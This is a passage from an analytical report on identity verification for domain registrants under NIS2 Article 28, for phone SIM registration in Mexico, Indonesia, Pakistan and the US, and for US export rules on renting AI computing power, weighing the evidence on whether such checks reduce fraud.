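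Article 28 also puts verification on firmer legal ground. According to *NIS2 Directive*, the minutes of an October 2023 workshop held by the German internet trade association eco, Gemma Carolillo of the European Commission said that registrars would now process registration data under a legal obligation, which the GDPR accepts as a basis. eco says the article also covers resellers and proxy services. ICANN's disclosure rules had not covered the names behind proxies.

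Lawyers disagree about what the ban on duplicate collection means. Moynihan (2024) explains in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* that some think only one company has to ask the registrant for the data, but every company in the chain must then hold a copy. Others think the aim is to avoid multiple copies. The second reading is better for privacy because each extra database can leak.

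### Germany, Austria and Denmark

Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania met the deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings against the other 23 countries. Germany's bill lapsed when its government collapsed in November 2024. The German law took effect on 6 December 2025 with no transition period, according to the trade news site webhosting.today (2026).

DENIC, the .de registry, has introduced its checks in stages. Since 28 January 2026 its system has rejected registrations without a real phone number, and anyone who registers a domain or changes their contact details has had to confirm those details through an emailed link, according to the registrar IONOS. Several things can trigger a fuller check, including an invalid email address, many registrations in a short time, suspected phishing and a trademark complaint, according to *Domain owner verification* (2026), a help page from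 the large German hosting company Hetzner. The holder must then send proof of identity, such as an identity card or an extract from the company register. Since 14 April 2026 holders have also received a yearly request to check their data, and they have until April 2027 to add missing phone numbers to older domains, according to the registrar OXXA.

Austria's parliament passed its law on 12 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 October 2026. According to *NIS2 and NISG2026*, a guide by the Austrian registry nic.at, domain holders have to prove their identity only if a review finds discrepancies. Private individuals then send a copy of a passport or similar document and proof of address, such as a utility bill. The law also stops companies from hiding their phone number and email address, so nic.at advises them to list a general address instead of an employee's.

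Denmark's registry, Punktum dk, was already checking identities under an older Danish law. Its *Implementation of NIS2* (2024) set out a new division of work, in which each registrar chooses whether to verify its own customers or leave this to the registry. The tools for registrars became available on 14 January 2026, but Punktum dk did not require registrars to start using them that day.

| | Germany (.de) | Austria (.at) | Denmark (.dk) |
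|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove their identity | Holders whose data or behaviour looks suspicious | Holders whose data shows discrepancies | All Danish holders, and foreign holders with a raised risk score |
| Usual proof | Identity card or company register extract | Identity document and proof of address | National electronic ID for Danes, documents for foreigners |
| Time before an unverified domain stops working | Usually 14 to 30 days | 21 days | None for high-risk foreigners, who must pass before it works; 30 days for low-risk ones |
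| What happens next | Up to 90 days' quarantine, then deletion | 30 days to comply, then revocation | Deletion |

The German and Austrian deadlines protect honest people who miss an email, but they give a phisher plenty of time, much as ICANN's 15-day rule did. An Austrian registrar can act sooner if the data is grossly incorrect, and some German deadlines are shorter. Only the Danish procedure routinely stops a suspicious buyer from using the domain before the check, so results from Denmark may not carry over to Germany and Austria.

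### Why registrars face different procedures

Article 28 leaves open who verifies a registrant, which details they check and how. Practices differ partly because national electronic IDs vary, according to *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch domain .nl. Danes can use their electronic ID to register a domain, but the Dutch equivalent works only with government bodies. A company in one country also cannot easily check an electronic ID from another.

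Governments have also added their own rules. Moynihan reports that Croatia makes registrars keep data for 25 years after the customer's right to the domain ends, and that Belgium wants answers to emergency requests within 24 hours. A Czech draft provided for fines of about $2 million per offence.

SIDN gives the example of a Belgian registrar that sells a .nl domain to a French person living in Spain. At the 2023 workshop, Finn Petersen of the Danish Business Authority said that jurisdiction depends on where the company has its main establishment, which would mean Belgian rules. A Dutch official at the same workshop thought a similar case was still unclear. SIDN would prefer the law of the registry's country to apply, here the Netherlands. Every registrar selling .nl would then face the same rule, and registrars already follow different rules for different domain endings.

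Peter Vergote of DNS Belgium, which runs .be, warned that registries outside Europe could choose their EU representative in the country with the weakest checks. Carolillo thought governments were unlikely to interpret the article so differently. A year later Moynihan found that the national laws clearly differed and warned of the same kind of forum shopping.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed stopping governments from adding requirements beyond its implementing acts, which are detailed EU rules. This might have little effect on domain checks, because Petersen had said that no implementing act would cover Article 28. In the meantime, the industry has a partial remedy in a contract annex that lets a registry and its registrars agree who does the verifying. Rickert, who wrote the annex for eco, describes it in *NIS2*. The operators of .wien, .koeln, .cologne and .tirol have adopted it.

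### What IONOS and Hetzner changed

IONOS used to sell a service that hid customers' details in WHOIS. It has withdrawn the service for all domain endings, and since 6 March 2026 it has published the contact details of companies and other organisations, according to its help page. It cites NIS2 and the registries' new rules as the reason. Article 28 of NIS2 gives IONOS a reason to stop hiding companies' details, but it is less obvious why the service had to end for private customers too. They lose little, because their details stay hidden under the GDPR.

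IONOS treats a customer as an organisation if the "Company" field contains anything, so it warns sole traders to empty the field if they don't want their details made public. This helps a photographer who works from home, but someone who runs a fake shop can also register as a private person and stay out of the public record unless another check catches them.

Not every registrar has changed its products. According to webhosting.today, GoDaddy, Hostinger and Namecheap had made no changes specific to NIS2 by March 2026.

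Hetzner's own pages do not support the same article's claim that the company checks new customers' identities in response to NIS2. Hetzner's *Data Privacy* confirms that the company may ask for an identity document, but only in some cases, such as when a customer's details look doubtful. Hetzner gives fraud prevention as the purpose and cites two legal grounds, its legitimate interest and, where the service depends on the check, its contract with the customer. A company acting under a legal duty would normally cite that duty. Moreover, Article 28 applies to domain names, not rented servers.

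The law therefore requires Hetzner to take part in checks on .de holders but does not seem to require the checks it runs on people who rent servers. Under Hetzner's *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024), which it has since revised, customers can avoid showing a document by prepaying with a credit card in their own name. Hetzner also looks closely at unusually large first orders. These practices seem aimed more at preventing unpaid bills and the use of stolen cards than at recording customers' identities.

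Hetzner partly automated its identity checks using iDenfy, a Lithuanian verification company. According to the payments news site The Paypers, iDenfy's system replaced a multi-step manual process. iDenfy keeps the data for two months, while Hetzner deletes document data immediately when it does the check itself. Hetzner keeps paying customers' account data for 14 years because of tax and commercial law. An investigator who asks a year after the check could therefore still get the customer's name and contact details, but probably not a copy of the passport.

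### Fake shops in Denmark

Denmark has the best evidence that identity checks can reduce abuse within one domain ending. In November 2017, a study for DIFO, the organisation responsible for .dk, found 3,075 active web shops that were probably scams. These made up 6.73% of all active .dk shops, according to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* (2018). Many looked like ordinary shops but sold counterfeit goods.

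From November 2017, Danish customers had to use NemID, the national electronic ID at the time, and the registry compared the result with the population or company register. Foreign customers, whom DIFO had previously checked by letter, got a risk score instead. DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) explains that the score drew on international sources, such as spam data, and on patterns in more than 2,000 domains that the police had seized. DIFO also checked existing customers, which CNNIC had not done when it tightened the rules for .cn.

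By the end of March 2018 the number of suspected shops had fallen to 475, or 1.03%. After DIFO tightened its checks on foreigners again, the number fell to about 50, or 0.12%, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*. By June 2018 DIFO had removed 3,816 domains because customers had not documented their identity. A note to the figures mentions only four cases in which DIFO rejected documents it had received. Most of the other customers apparently never answered, which suggests that the fraudsters found it easier to give up a domain than to forge a passport.

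The registry is reporting on its own policy, but its figures are still fairly convincing. It deleted the domains itself, so the link between the check and the fall is much more direct than in Mexico's extortion figures. The checks also don't seem to have driven out many honest shops, since DIFO's percentages imply that .dk had about 46,000 active shops in both November 2017 and March 2018.

Other measures account for some of the fall. Danish courts ordered seizures of .dk domains over the same period, at the request of economic crime prosecutors. The registry, Punktum dk, also publishes most registrants' names, and it links the fall to this as well as to the checks. DIFO's totals don't show how much each measure contributed, or how much of the fall came from the risk score alone.

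It is less clear whether Danish shoppers met fewer fake shops overall or only fewer with .dk addresses. In 2017 the EU's intellectual property office found more than 21,000 suspected fake shops on re-registered domains in Sweden, Germany, Britain and Spain, according to Vigilance Security Magazine. The office also thought that one or a few businesses might be running thousands of them, Securing Industry reports. A business of that size could lose its .dk domains and continue operating on others.

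A later Danish figure is weak evidence of displacement. When it wrote its report on 2025, Punktum dk counted 3,578 domains that Danish telecom companies were blocking under orders. Only seven ended in .dk, while 1,009 ended in .com. Danes can clearly still reach many illegal sites under other endings. But many of these were gambling sites, and blocking is most useful against domains that Danish authorities can't shut down at the source, so the list would probably contain few .dk domains even without identity checks. A better test would count fake shops aimed at Danes under every ending, before and after November 2017.

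The Danish figures have still influenced the debate in Germany. Verbraucherzentrale, the German consumer organisation, compared six European registration procedures and concluded that Denmark's made it hardest to register a domain for a fake shop. At the time, DENIC did not check registrants' identities.

### What attracts phishers to a registrar

*INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), an ICANN-funded study first released in 2024, compared many registrars and domain endings at once. The researchers started with 534,000 phishing links that three monitoring services had reported between August 2023 and January 2024. They kept only domains that had been registered within 90 days before the report and went out of service within a month after it, which excluded most legitimate sites that hackers had taken over. They then matched the domains to data on registrars' prices and services,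 which left 14,474 malicious domains under 165 endings, and sampled about 15,400 harmless domains for comparison.

They then built two statistical models from 14 features, most of which combined several of the original 73. The first model estimates how many malicious domains each combination of registrar and domain ending attracts, such as .top domains sold by NameSilo. The second estimates the odds that a given domain is malicious, which shows whether a feature appeals more to phishers than to other customers.

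| Feature | Number of malicious domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% | −19% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% | No clear effect |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% | +1.3% |
| Software access for opening accounts or buying domains | +401% | No clear effect |
| Free web hosting | +88% | No clear effect |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% | No clear effect |
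| Free security certificate | −81% | No clear effect |

An important weakness of the first model is that its 14 features do not include how many domains a registrar sells under each ending, so a popular registrar can look attractive to phishers because it attracts everyone. Restrictions also reduce honest sales, which would lower the number of malicious domains even if phishers' share of sales stayed the same. The result for free certificates is also a reason for caution, because phishers want certificates too and have no obvious reason to avoid free ones.

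The second model addresses much of this problem by adding harmless domains. Only discounts and restrictions still show an effect, and the contact check no longer does. This weakens the case for a government to rely on an emailed code to satisfy Article 28, though the model can't rule out a modest benefit.

The 19% figure may understate the effect of restrictions. Nosyk and colleagues describe a logistic model, which works with odds, but their results table lists a residual variance of 0.13. That value suits an ordinary linear model, while software normally reports about 3.29 for a logistic one. If the table comes from a linear model, restrictions lower the probability of abuse by about 21 percentage points. A 19% fall in the odds would lower it by only about five points from a starting probability of 50%.

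Either way, the result covers 14 rules grouped as "restrictions", only one of which requires identification, so it does not estimate the effect of identity checks alone. Other rules limit a domain to local residents, certain professions or members of an organisation. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) nevertheless attributes the 63% fall to registrars that use identity verification, registration delays or business checks. ICANN adds that these measures did not appear to deter legitimate customers, while Nosyk and colleagues think restrictions may deter some of them.

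ICANN warns that the results are correlations. It also contrasts .dk with .cn, which also requires identity checks but remains one of the most abused domain endings, and concludes that the quality of the checks matters.

The study shows where phishers chose to register domains while they had alternatives, so it cannot show how they would respond if every registry verified identities. Nosyk and colleagues think they might steal identities or hack legitimate websites instead.

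They also found that the speed of suspension had almost no effect on where phishers registered. But the typical domain in the sample went offline about an hour after a monitoring service reported it, and the researchers had excluded domains that stayed up for more than a month. This left few slow registrars to compare with the fast ones, so the finding doesn't show that fast suspension is useless.

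Phishers still have plenty of alternatives. Rose and Aaron (2026) told ICANN's board that security companies had already blocklisted 10% of all generic domains registered in 2025. They estimated that bad actors had registered about 16.8 million, or 20% of the year's total. The different starting dates of the NIS2 laws now allow a better test of verification. If it works, abuse should fall in .de after April 2026 and in .at after October, compared with endings whose rules have not changed. If the abuse only moves, it should rise in other endings by about as much as it falls in these two.

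### Cost, lost sales and resellers

Domain companies objected to Article 28 before most governments had written their laws to implement it. At the 2023 workshop, Dirk Jumpertz of EURid, the .eu registry, said that the Belgian regulator had first proposed verifying every registration. That would have meant seven checks a minute, or about 3.7 million a year. The checks would cost more than $140 million a year at the $39 that the US Commerce Department assumed for one cloud customer. Automated checks should cost far less, but a domain often brings in only a few dollars a year. EURid and the regulator then discussed risk assessments for new registrations instead. Germany and Austria also ask only some holders for proof.

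CENTR, which represents European country registries, argues that the cost will make European domains less competitive and push small companies out of the market. SIDN expects customers to move to countries where registration is cheap and easy, and notes that low prices especially attract people with dubious motives. INFERMAL's results on discounts support that last point. The Danish shop figures offer some reassurance about lost customers, but most Danes already used an electronic ID. A Dutch or Spanish registrar may have to ask for a photo of the customer's passport, and more of its customers could give up halfway.

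Customers may also mistake the check for a scam. Jumpertz pointed out that many registrants have never heard of the registry that emails them, and that some ignore the message and lose their website. DNS Belgium switches off an unverified domain but keeps it registered until its yearly renewal, so the customer still has time to restore it.

Resellers make this confusion more likely. Amadeu Abril i Abril of COREhub, a registrar that sells only through resellers, said that registrants might treat its emails as spam because they had bought their domains from someone else. He wanted a single check per domain and no legal duty to verify at the reseller level. Carolillo replied that the directive explicitly includes resellers, but said the industry could keep its existing division of work as long as companies published their procedures. Systems still have to be rebuilt, and Openprovider, a Dutch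 company that supplies resellers, has warned them that the new checks may break their existing software.

Some participants doubted that the rule was necessary. Brian Cimbolic of Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, said that rewarding registrars for healthy registration patterns had cut abuse by about 76% and that registration data was not essential to this work. Margie Milam of Meta replied for the investigators that WHOIS data helped her company connect domains and find larger networks of abuse. Volker Greimann, by then at Team Internet, argued that determined criminals would get around the checks. He added that stricter checks could make fraud harder for registrars to spot. A wrong postcode in a fake address is a warning sign, and a criminal who has to use a real person's identity will no longer make that mistake.

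## The new phone registers of 2026

While European registries were adding checks on domain holders, several governments were doing the same for phone lines. Of these governments, Mexico's had failed most often before. It repealed its first register, RENAUT, in 2012, and the Supreme Court struck down a second in 2022. A third took effect in January 2026.

### The register that the court rejected

An April 2021 law created Mexico's second register. It required operators to collect each customer's biometric data, name, address and identity number for a database run by the telecoms regulator. Customers who refused would have lost their lines. The Supreme Court suspended the law and then annulled the register in April 2022, before enrolment began.

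In assessing whether the register was proportionate, the judges accepted fighting crime as a legitimate aim but found the register unnecessary, because the state could pursue phone crime in ways that intruded less on the privacy of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. The ruling conflicts less with *Breyer* than it appears to, because Germany's register held no fingerprints or facial images.

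### Linking every line to a population number

The third register links each line to its holder's CURP, the same population register code that RENAUT relied on. The register's stated purpose is to fight crimes such as extortion by phone. A CURP is not secret, because it appears on voter cards and people give it to schools and employers. The link is therefore only as reliable as the operator's check that the person giving the code is its owner.

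On 21 May the regulator, the CRT, allowed two operators, Movistar and Izzi, to register customers on monthly contracts without a new check, using data they already held. *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that customers of both companies, and of AT&T, then complained of receiving messages confirming registrations they had never made. Operators usually know their contract customers fairly well, so most of these registrations are probably correct. But the customers had no chance to object or to say that somebody else used the line.

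Prepaid customers had to register themselves, and many did not. On 25 June the CRT extended the deadline, giving each unlinked prepaid line a new date based on the last digit of its number, according to Forbes México's *Gobierno extiende plazo para registrar líneas telefónicas* (2026). Contract lines were already enrolled, but operators would suspend prepaid lines that were not registered by their new date (El Financiero's *Registro de líneas móviles en México* (2026)).

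Lines ending in 0 came first, in mid-August. Those ending in 3 had lost service by 5 October, and those ending in 7 by early December. These dates fit a schedule of one digit about every 15 days, in numerical order, so the last group's deadline would fall around the new year.

The first cut-off suspended 4.4 million lines, almost a third of all Mexican numbers ending in 0 if last digits are evenly spread. The CRT expected to reactivate about 2.6 million of them within days, according to El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión’ en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026), so it presumably thought many of the others were no longer in use. The October cut-off for numbers ending in 3 suspended only 2.2 million. Perhaps more people had registered after seeing others lose service in August, or the CRT had removed more unused lines from the count by then.

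Telcel, which has 53.8% of the country's lines, admitted to failures in its registration platform that also affected prepaid top-ups, and employees of AT&T and Movistar described technical problems at their companies. Some of the people cut off in August may therefore have tried to register and failed. Gutiérrez (2026) explains in *Las telefónicas están diseñadas para conectar, no para suspender millones de líneas* that phone networks are built to keep customers connected, so suspending millions of lines at once meant coordinating several systems that nobody had designed for that purpose.

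Gutiérrez reports that operators invested millions in the register. Pakistan's fingerprint campaign cost 60 cents a line, and at that rate Mexico's linked lines would have cost about $65 million. The actual cost could be well below that if most customers registered online, because Pakistan's operators had to buy fingerprint machines for their shops.

### How many lines, and how many people

By 5 December operators had linked 107,828,727 lines, or 89.9% of the CRT's target of 120 million, according to El Imparcial's *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México al 5 de diciembre* (2026). Medina's *José Merino celebra que México alcance 100 millones de líneas celulares vinculadas* (2026) describes the 120 million as the projection for the end of the year. But in November the CRT's own figures showed 144 million existing lines, according to Pulso San Luis' *Suman más de 100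 millones de líneas registradas* (2026), and the register covers 75% of that total. The difference between the two totals is close to the 25 million disused lines that the CRT removed.

Removing abandoned lines is reasonable, since nobody loses anything when a forgotten SIM stops working. But it is hard to tell a forgotten SIM from one that somebody keeps for emergencies.

The linked lines also outnumber Mexico's 103.2 million mobile phone users, according to Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026). The total can exceed the number of users even if some have no line in their own name, because many people have two lines, companies have thousands, and parents register lines for their children.

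Mexico lost 7.6 million mobile lines in the first nine months of 2026. The timing suggests that most were not disconnected because of the register, although El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026) describes them that way. The market had already lost 4.9 million lines by the end of June, according to figures from the consultancy The CIU in El Punto Crítico's *Causa pérdida de 4.9 millones de líneas móviles el registro obligatorio* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, almost two-thirds of the loss came before operators suspended anyone.

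The CIU blames the register for the fall in lines, but says this was because people stopped adding lines, while cancellations did not speed up much. Cheap prepaid offers had encouraged customers to pick up extra SIMs, and the new paperwork made that less attractive. Jentzsch found a similar slowdown in Africa after registration laws, but could not tell whether people were losing phone access or just spare SIMs. The Mexican figures suggest they were losing spare SIMs, because operators' service revenue rose 7.7% in the year to the second quarter even as the number of lines fell.

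But revenue is a weak guide to how the poorest customers are affected, because they spend so little. A farm worker who keeps a prepaid line mainly to receive calls could lose it without any visible effect on Telcel's accounts. El Imparcial reports, however, that suspended customers can get their lines back as soon as they register.

Telcel, AT&T and Movistar lost customers, while virtual operators, which sell service over other companies' networks, grew by 7.2% in a year to 29 million lines. Lower prices may explain this growth, but it would be worth investigating whether virtual operators also verified identities less strictly, because a fraudster would look for the operator with the weakest checks, much as spammers looked for the cheapest domain ending.

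### Extortion and the last digit

The register's success against extortion will be hard to judge from official figures. Mexican authorities open roughly 10,000 extortion cases a year, but the national statistics institute estimates from its household survey that there are several million incidents, most of them by phone. More than nine in ten never reach the authorities. A small change in victims' willingness to report could therefore outweigh any change in the crime itself, which was one of the problems with the figures used against RENAUT.

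The household survey avoids that problem because its data come directly from respondents. It comes out each autumn and covers the previous calendar year, so results for 2026 should arrive in autumn 2027. The register's effect will be hard to separate from that of the government's other measures against extortion, because the register was introduced in stages that year and there is no comparable country without one to measure against.

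The deadlines allow something much closer to that comparison. The last digit of a phone number is close to random, so people whose numbers end in 0 should be no richer, younger or more likely to commit crimes than people whose numbers end in 9. Unlinked prepaid lines ending in 0 stopped working from mid-August, while those ending in 9 could keep working for months. A police campaign or a change in reporting habits would affect both groups equally.

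To use this, a researcher needs the numbers from which victims say extortionists called them, or just the last digits. Suppose that victims report 1,000 such numbers every two weeks, 100 for each digit, and that reports of numbers ending in 0 fall to 60 after the August cut-off. The fall could mean two quite different things:

| Numbers reported in two weeks | Before the cut-off | Extortionists switch to other lines | Some extortionists stop |
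|---|---|---|---|
| Ending in 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Ending in 1 to 9 | 900 | 940 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 960 |

The first possibility, displacement from one digit to another, leaves victims no better off. Distinguishing it from a real fall in extortion is harder than detecting the drop for a single digit. Chance alone would typically move a single digit's count by about 10, so a drop of 40 stands out immediately. The total would typically vary by more than 30, so a drop of 40 in the total could easily be noise. A researcher would need several months of reports to tell whether extortion had fallen or moved.

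The design gets more informative with each cut-off. When only numbers ending in 9 have yet to reach theirs, extortionists who avoid registered lines have few Mexican prepaid lines left to move to, so extortion reports should either concentrate on those numbers or decline. After the last cut-off there is no comparison group, but a researcher could still analyse the old reports.

Several things would make a difference between digits harder to detect. Many customers registered well before their deadline, so the dates affected only a minority of lines. Callers can make a false number appear on the victim's phone, use a foreign SIM or switch to a messaging app. None of the dates would affect an extortionist who has registered a line in someone else's name. If the counts show no difference between digits, that could be because extortionists had already found such lines.

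The authorities could make this test possible by publishing the date and last digit of each reported number. This would pose almost no risk to privacy, because one digit is not enough to identify anyone.

### Faces, irises and limits on lines

Indonesia has moved on from identity numbers, which Mexico started with, to live face checks. This is a sensible next step because quoting an identity number proves very little after the 2022 leak of Indonesian SIM records. The government has said that people use others' identities to register SIMs for spreading hoaxes, online gambling, spam and fraud. Commsrisk, a news site on telecoms risk, says the check should also help operators recover numbers that have fallen out of use.

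*Biometric SIM registration hit 9.3 million as govt cracks down on misuse* (Khalisha, 2026) reports that Indonesians had made 9.3 million registrations with the face check by July 2026, about 3% of the 310 million numbers in use. The communications ministry had already found some retailers fraudulently bypassing the procedure, which shops also had an incentive to do under paper registration.

Commsrisk reports that South Korea also ran a national trial of face checks for people buying a new SIM or handset, and that the checks were set to become compulsory for its citizens on 23 March 2026.

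Pakistan has used biometric matching for SIM registration for a decade. Officials there say stolen fingerprints still undermine registration, and they are considering iris scans as a second check, according to Macdonald (2026), in *Pakistan weighs iris biometrics for SIM registration as identity theft persists*.

An iris is probably harder to steal than a fingerprint, which people leave on things they touch. Iris scans would therefore help against the gangs who copied prints onto silicone. They would help much less against dishonest shops, because a seller who tricks a poor woman into putting her finger on a scanner could trick her into looking into a camera too. The state would also need a reliable iris record for everyone who buys a SIM, and shops would need new scanners.

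South Africa began with paper registration in 2009 and may now follow Pakistan in adopting biometric checks. Under draft rules from its regulator, Icasa, the biometrics of new and existing customers would be matched against the home affairs department's records, and each customer could hold at most five numbers (McLeod (2026), in *Icasa wants your fingerprint before you can get a Sim card*). Including existing customers makes the plan much more expensive and disruptive, as Pakistan and Mexico both found, but without this step criminals could keep using old lines registered under false names.

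The five-line limit may matter as much as the biometrics. Someone who needs 1,000 lines would have to recruit at least 200 people to register them, any of whom could talk to the police. But a small business, or a family in which one person with identity papers registers everyone's phone, could also reach the limit quite quickly. Singapore set its limit for contract lines at ten.

### What a phone number costs a fraudster

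Most evaluations of SIM rules look at crime or the number of lines. Researchers at the University of Cambridge instead studied what it costs to get round a check that relies on a phone number. When someone opens an account, a website often texts them a code and asks them to enter it. This is only validation, but it means that anyone who wants 10,000 fake accounts needs a lot of working numbers. Vendors with banks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, receive the codes and sell them.

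In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues used an index of vendors' prices to study this market from July 2024 to July 2025. They identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, which describes the index, they preferred vendors that openly published their prices and stock and whose codes were of similar quality. A program collects the prices for each platform in each country, and the index averages them, giving more weight to offers with more codes in stock.

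The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for five countries. The table lists them alongside each country's rule on buying a prepaid SIM.

| Country | Average price of one code | Must a SIM buyer show identification? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | Yes |
| Australia | $3.24 | Yes |
| United States | $0.26 | No |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | No |
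| Russia | $0.08 | Yes |

The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. Both explanations are plausible, because a vendor has to recover what it pays for a SIM and for the person who registers it, but five countries are too few to show how much each contributes. Russia has long required a passport to buy a SIM, yet its codes were the cheapest of the five, so an identity rule does not guarantee a high price. Cheap SIMs and careless or corrupt sellers could easily cancel its effect.

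Virtual numbers weaken the link further. Companies sell them in bulk for business use, and a vendor can use them without buying SIM cards, but many platforms have learned to block them. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked over 90% of the time, largely because of the difference between virtual and physical SIMs. A working account can therefore cost more than the listed price.

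A better test of SIM rules would follow the price in one country as its rule changes and compare it with prices in similar countries whose rules stayed the same. The index collects prices every day, so its data could be used to test Mexico around January and August 2026, or Indonesia around the start of its face check. If registration makes anonymous lines scarcer, codes from Mexico and Indonesia should become more expensive.

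After a new Russian law banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had stopped offering codes from Russian numbers by September 2025. The law seems to have removed these numbers from the open market, which the passport rule had not done, but vendors based in Russia went on selling codes from other countries' numbers.

Price matters most to people who need accounts in bulk. A thousand codes would cost $4,930 in Japan and $80 in Russia, which could determine whether a spam campaign is profitable. The difference would hardly matter to Victor, the parcel fraudster, because he needs only a few accounts.

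The effect of SIM rules also depends on whether victims can see where a number comes from. Most people who read a fake Facebook account's posts about an American election can't tell that it was registered with a Russian number, so strict SIM rules in the United States would do little to stop it. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number, and a foreign one looks suspicious. Codes for those two platforms cost an average of $1.02 and $0.89, compared with $0.08 for accounts at Meta. Their prices also rose by 15% and 12% in the 30 days before 61 national elections, while prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link to elections. A national SIM rule probably protects people best on services where the fraudster needs a local number.

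The vendors also have customers outside social media. COTSI's list of platforms includes Amazon Web Services, Google Firebase and OpenAI, so confirming a phone number by text message is a weak check on cloud customers too.

Britain has repeatedly declined to register SIM buyers and has instead targeted the vendors' equipment. In April 2025 it became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The law doesn't require ordinary customers to show anything. The index could reveal whether British codes become more expensive once the law takes effect.

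### The American proposal

The United States has never required identification to buy a prepaid SIM, but its telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), is considering it. Existing rules require phone companies to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are, but don't specify how. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), adopted on 30 April, criticizes some companies for doing too little and cites an estimate that phone scams take $850 million a year from their victims.

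The FCC asked for comments on making phone companies obtain a name, a physical address, a government identification number and another phone number from every new or renewing customer before providing service. Customers who make large numbers of calls would also have to state what they wanted the service for and give the internet addresses their calls would come from. According to the FCC's summary, the proposal covers mobile, landline and internet phone companies, which would have to obtain supporting records. They would keep the records for four years after the customer left and check again if warning signs appeared (DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026)).

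The FCC's idea is modeled on banking rules. American banks collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and keep them for five years after the account closes. The FCC's idea is stricter about timing, because a bank may verify the details within a reasonable time after opening the account. It is also more intrusive than the Commerce Department's cloud proposal, which left out national identity numbers and would have required providers to keep records for two years.

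The FCC proposed to calculate penalties per call, while on its other main points it only asked questions. A fixed fine costs a company the same whether its customer makes a thousand illegal calls or ten million, so large callers can be worth the risk. A penalty per call would give the company a reason to investigate large callers.

This part of the plan looks much better targeted than the identity check on ordinary customers. Most people who buy a prepaid SIM will never make a thousand calls in a day, and the FCC asked whether prepaid plans limit how many illegal calls anyone can make. The FCC worries about prepaid plans mainly because of SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and can send fraudulent texts through all of them. But a SIM box needs SIMs in bulk, so phone companies could question someone who buys 200 at once without asking for identification from everyone who buys one.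 The FCC also asked what phone companies already do about bulk purchases.

For now, the FCC has rejected a suggestion to let one phone company rely on a check already made by another, because it feared this would create a loophole. The drawback is that each company a customer uses would hold another copy of the same identity details.

Opponents concentrated on privacy. In *The FCC’s Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Liu and Quintin (2026) argued that the plan would collect vast amounts of personal information from everyone who wants a phone number and still fail to stop unwanted calls. In *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones*, Sood (2026) reported warnings from groups that support victims of domestic abuse that survivors could find it harder to get or keep a phone safely. A survivor may have left her identity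 papers behind, or may fear that her partner could find her through a phone company's records. By August, 16 groups had warned about the plan's effect on privacy (Techdirt, *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining*, 2026).

Comments closed on 27 July, and as of early December the FCC appears not to have adopted a final rule on customers' identities. It has moved faster against companies. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American phone numbers, to prevent scam calls and espionage (Phillips 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Barring a few named firms is far easier than identifying every American phone customer, but the barred firms might still get numbers through another company.

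## How far these precedents apply to renting computing power

A US export rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. It makes some chip sales depend on who will rent the chips afterwards.

### The export rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, now requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster, the volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing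 power used in US export controls.

The bureau already required a licence to send such chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. But in 2009 it took the position that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore legally rent them in a third country. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data centre contractor Introl, reports that INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and that Tencent arranged to use 15,000 through a Japanese provider.

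The rule depends on what the exporter knows, but under the bureau's guidance a warning sign creates a duty to inquire, and a company may not "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Under the new rule, chip exporters and data centres must also perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If a data centre starts supplying a significant volume to a Chinese-owned customer after the chip sale, its owner or operator needs a licence. The chip seller therefore has to ask the data centre who its customers will be, and the data centre has to find out who owns each new large customer.

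Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 chips from a data centre in Japan. It has a genuine certificate of incorporation, a local director and a bank account. A holding company in Dubai owns all its shares, and a company in Shanghai owns the holding company. The customer's papers prove only that the Singapore company exists. The data centre has to trace its ownership through two more companies to learn that a licence is needed.

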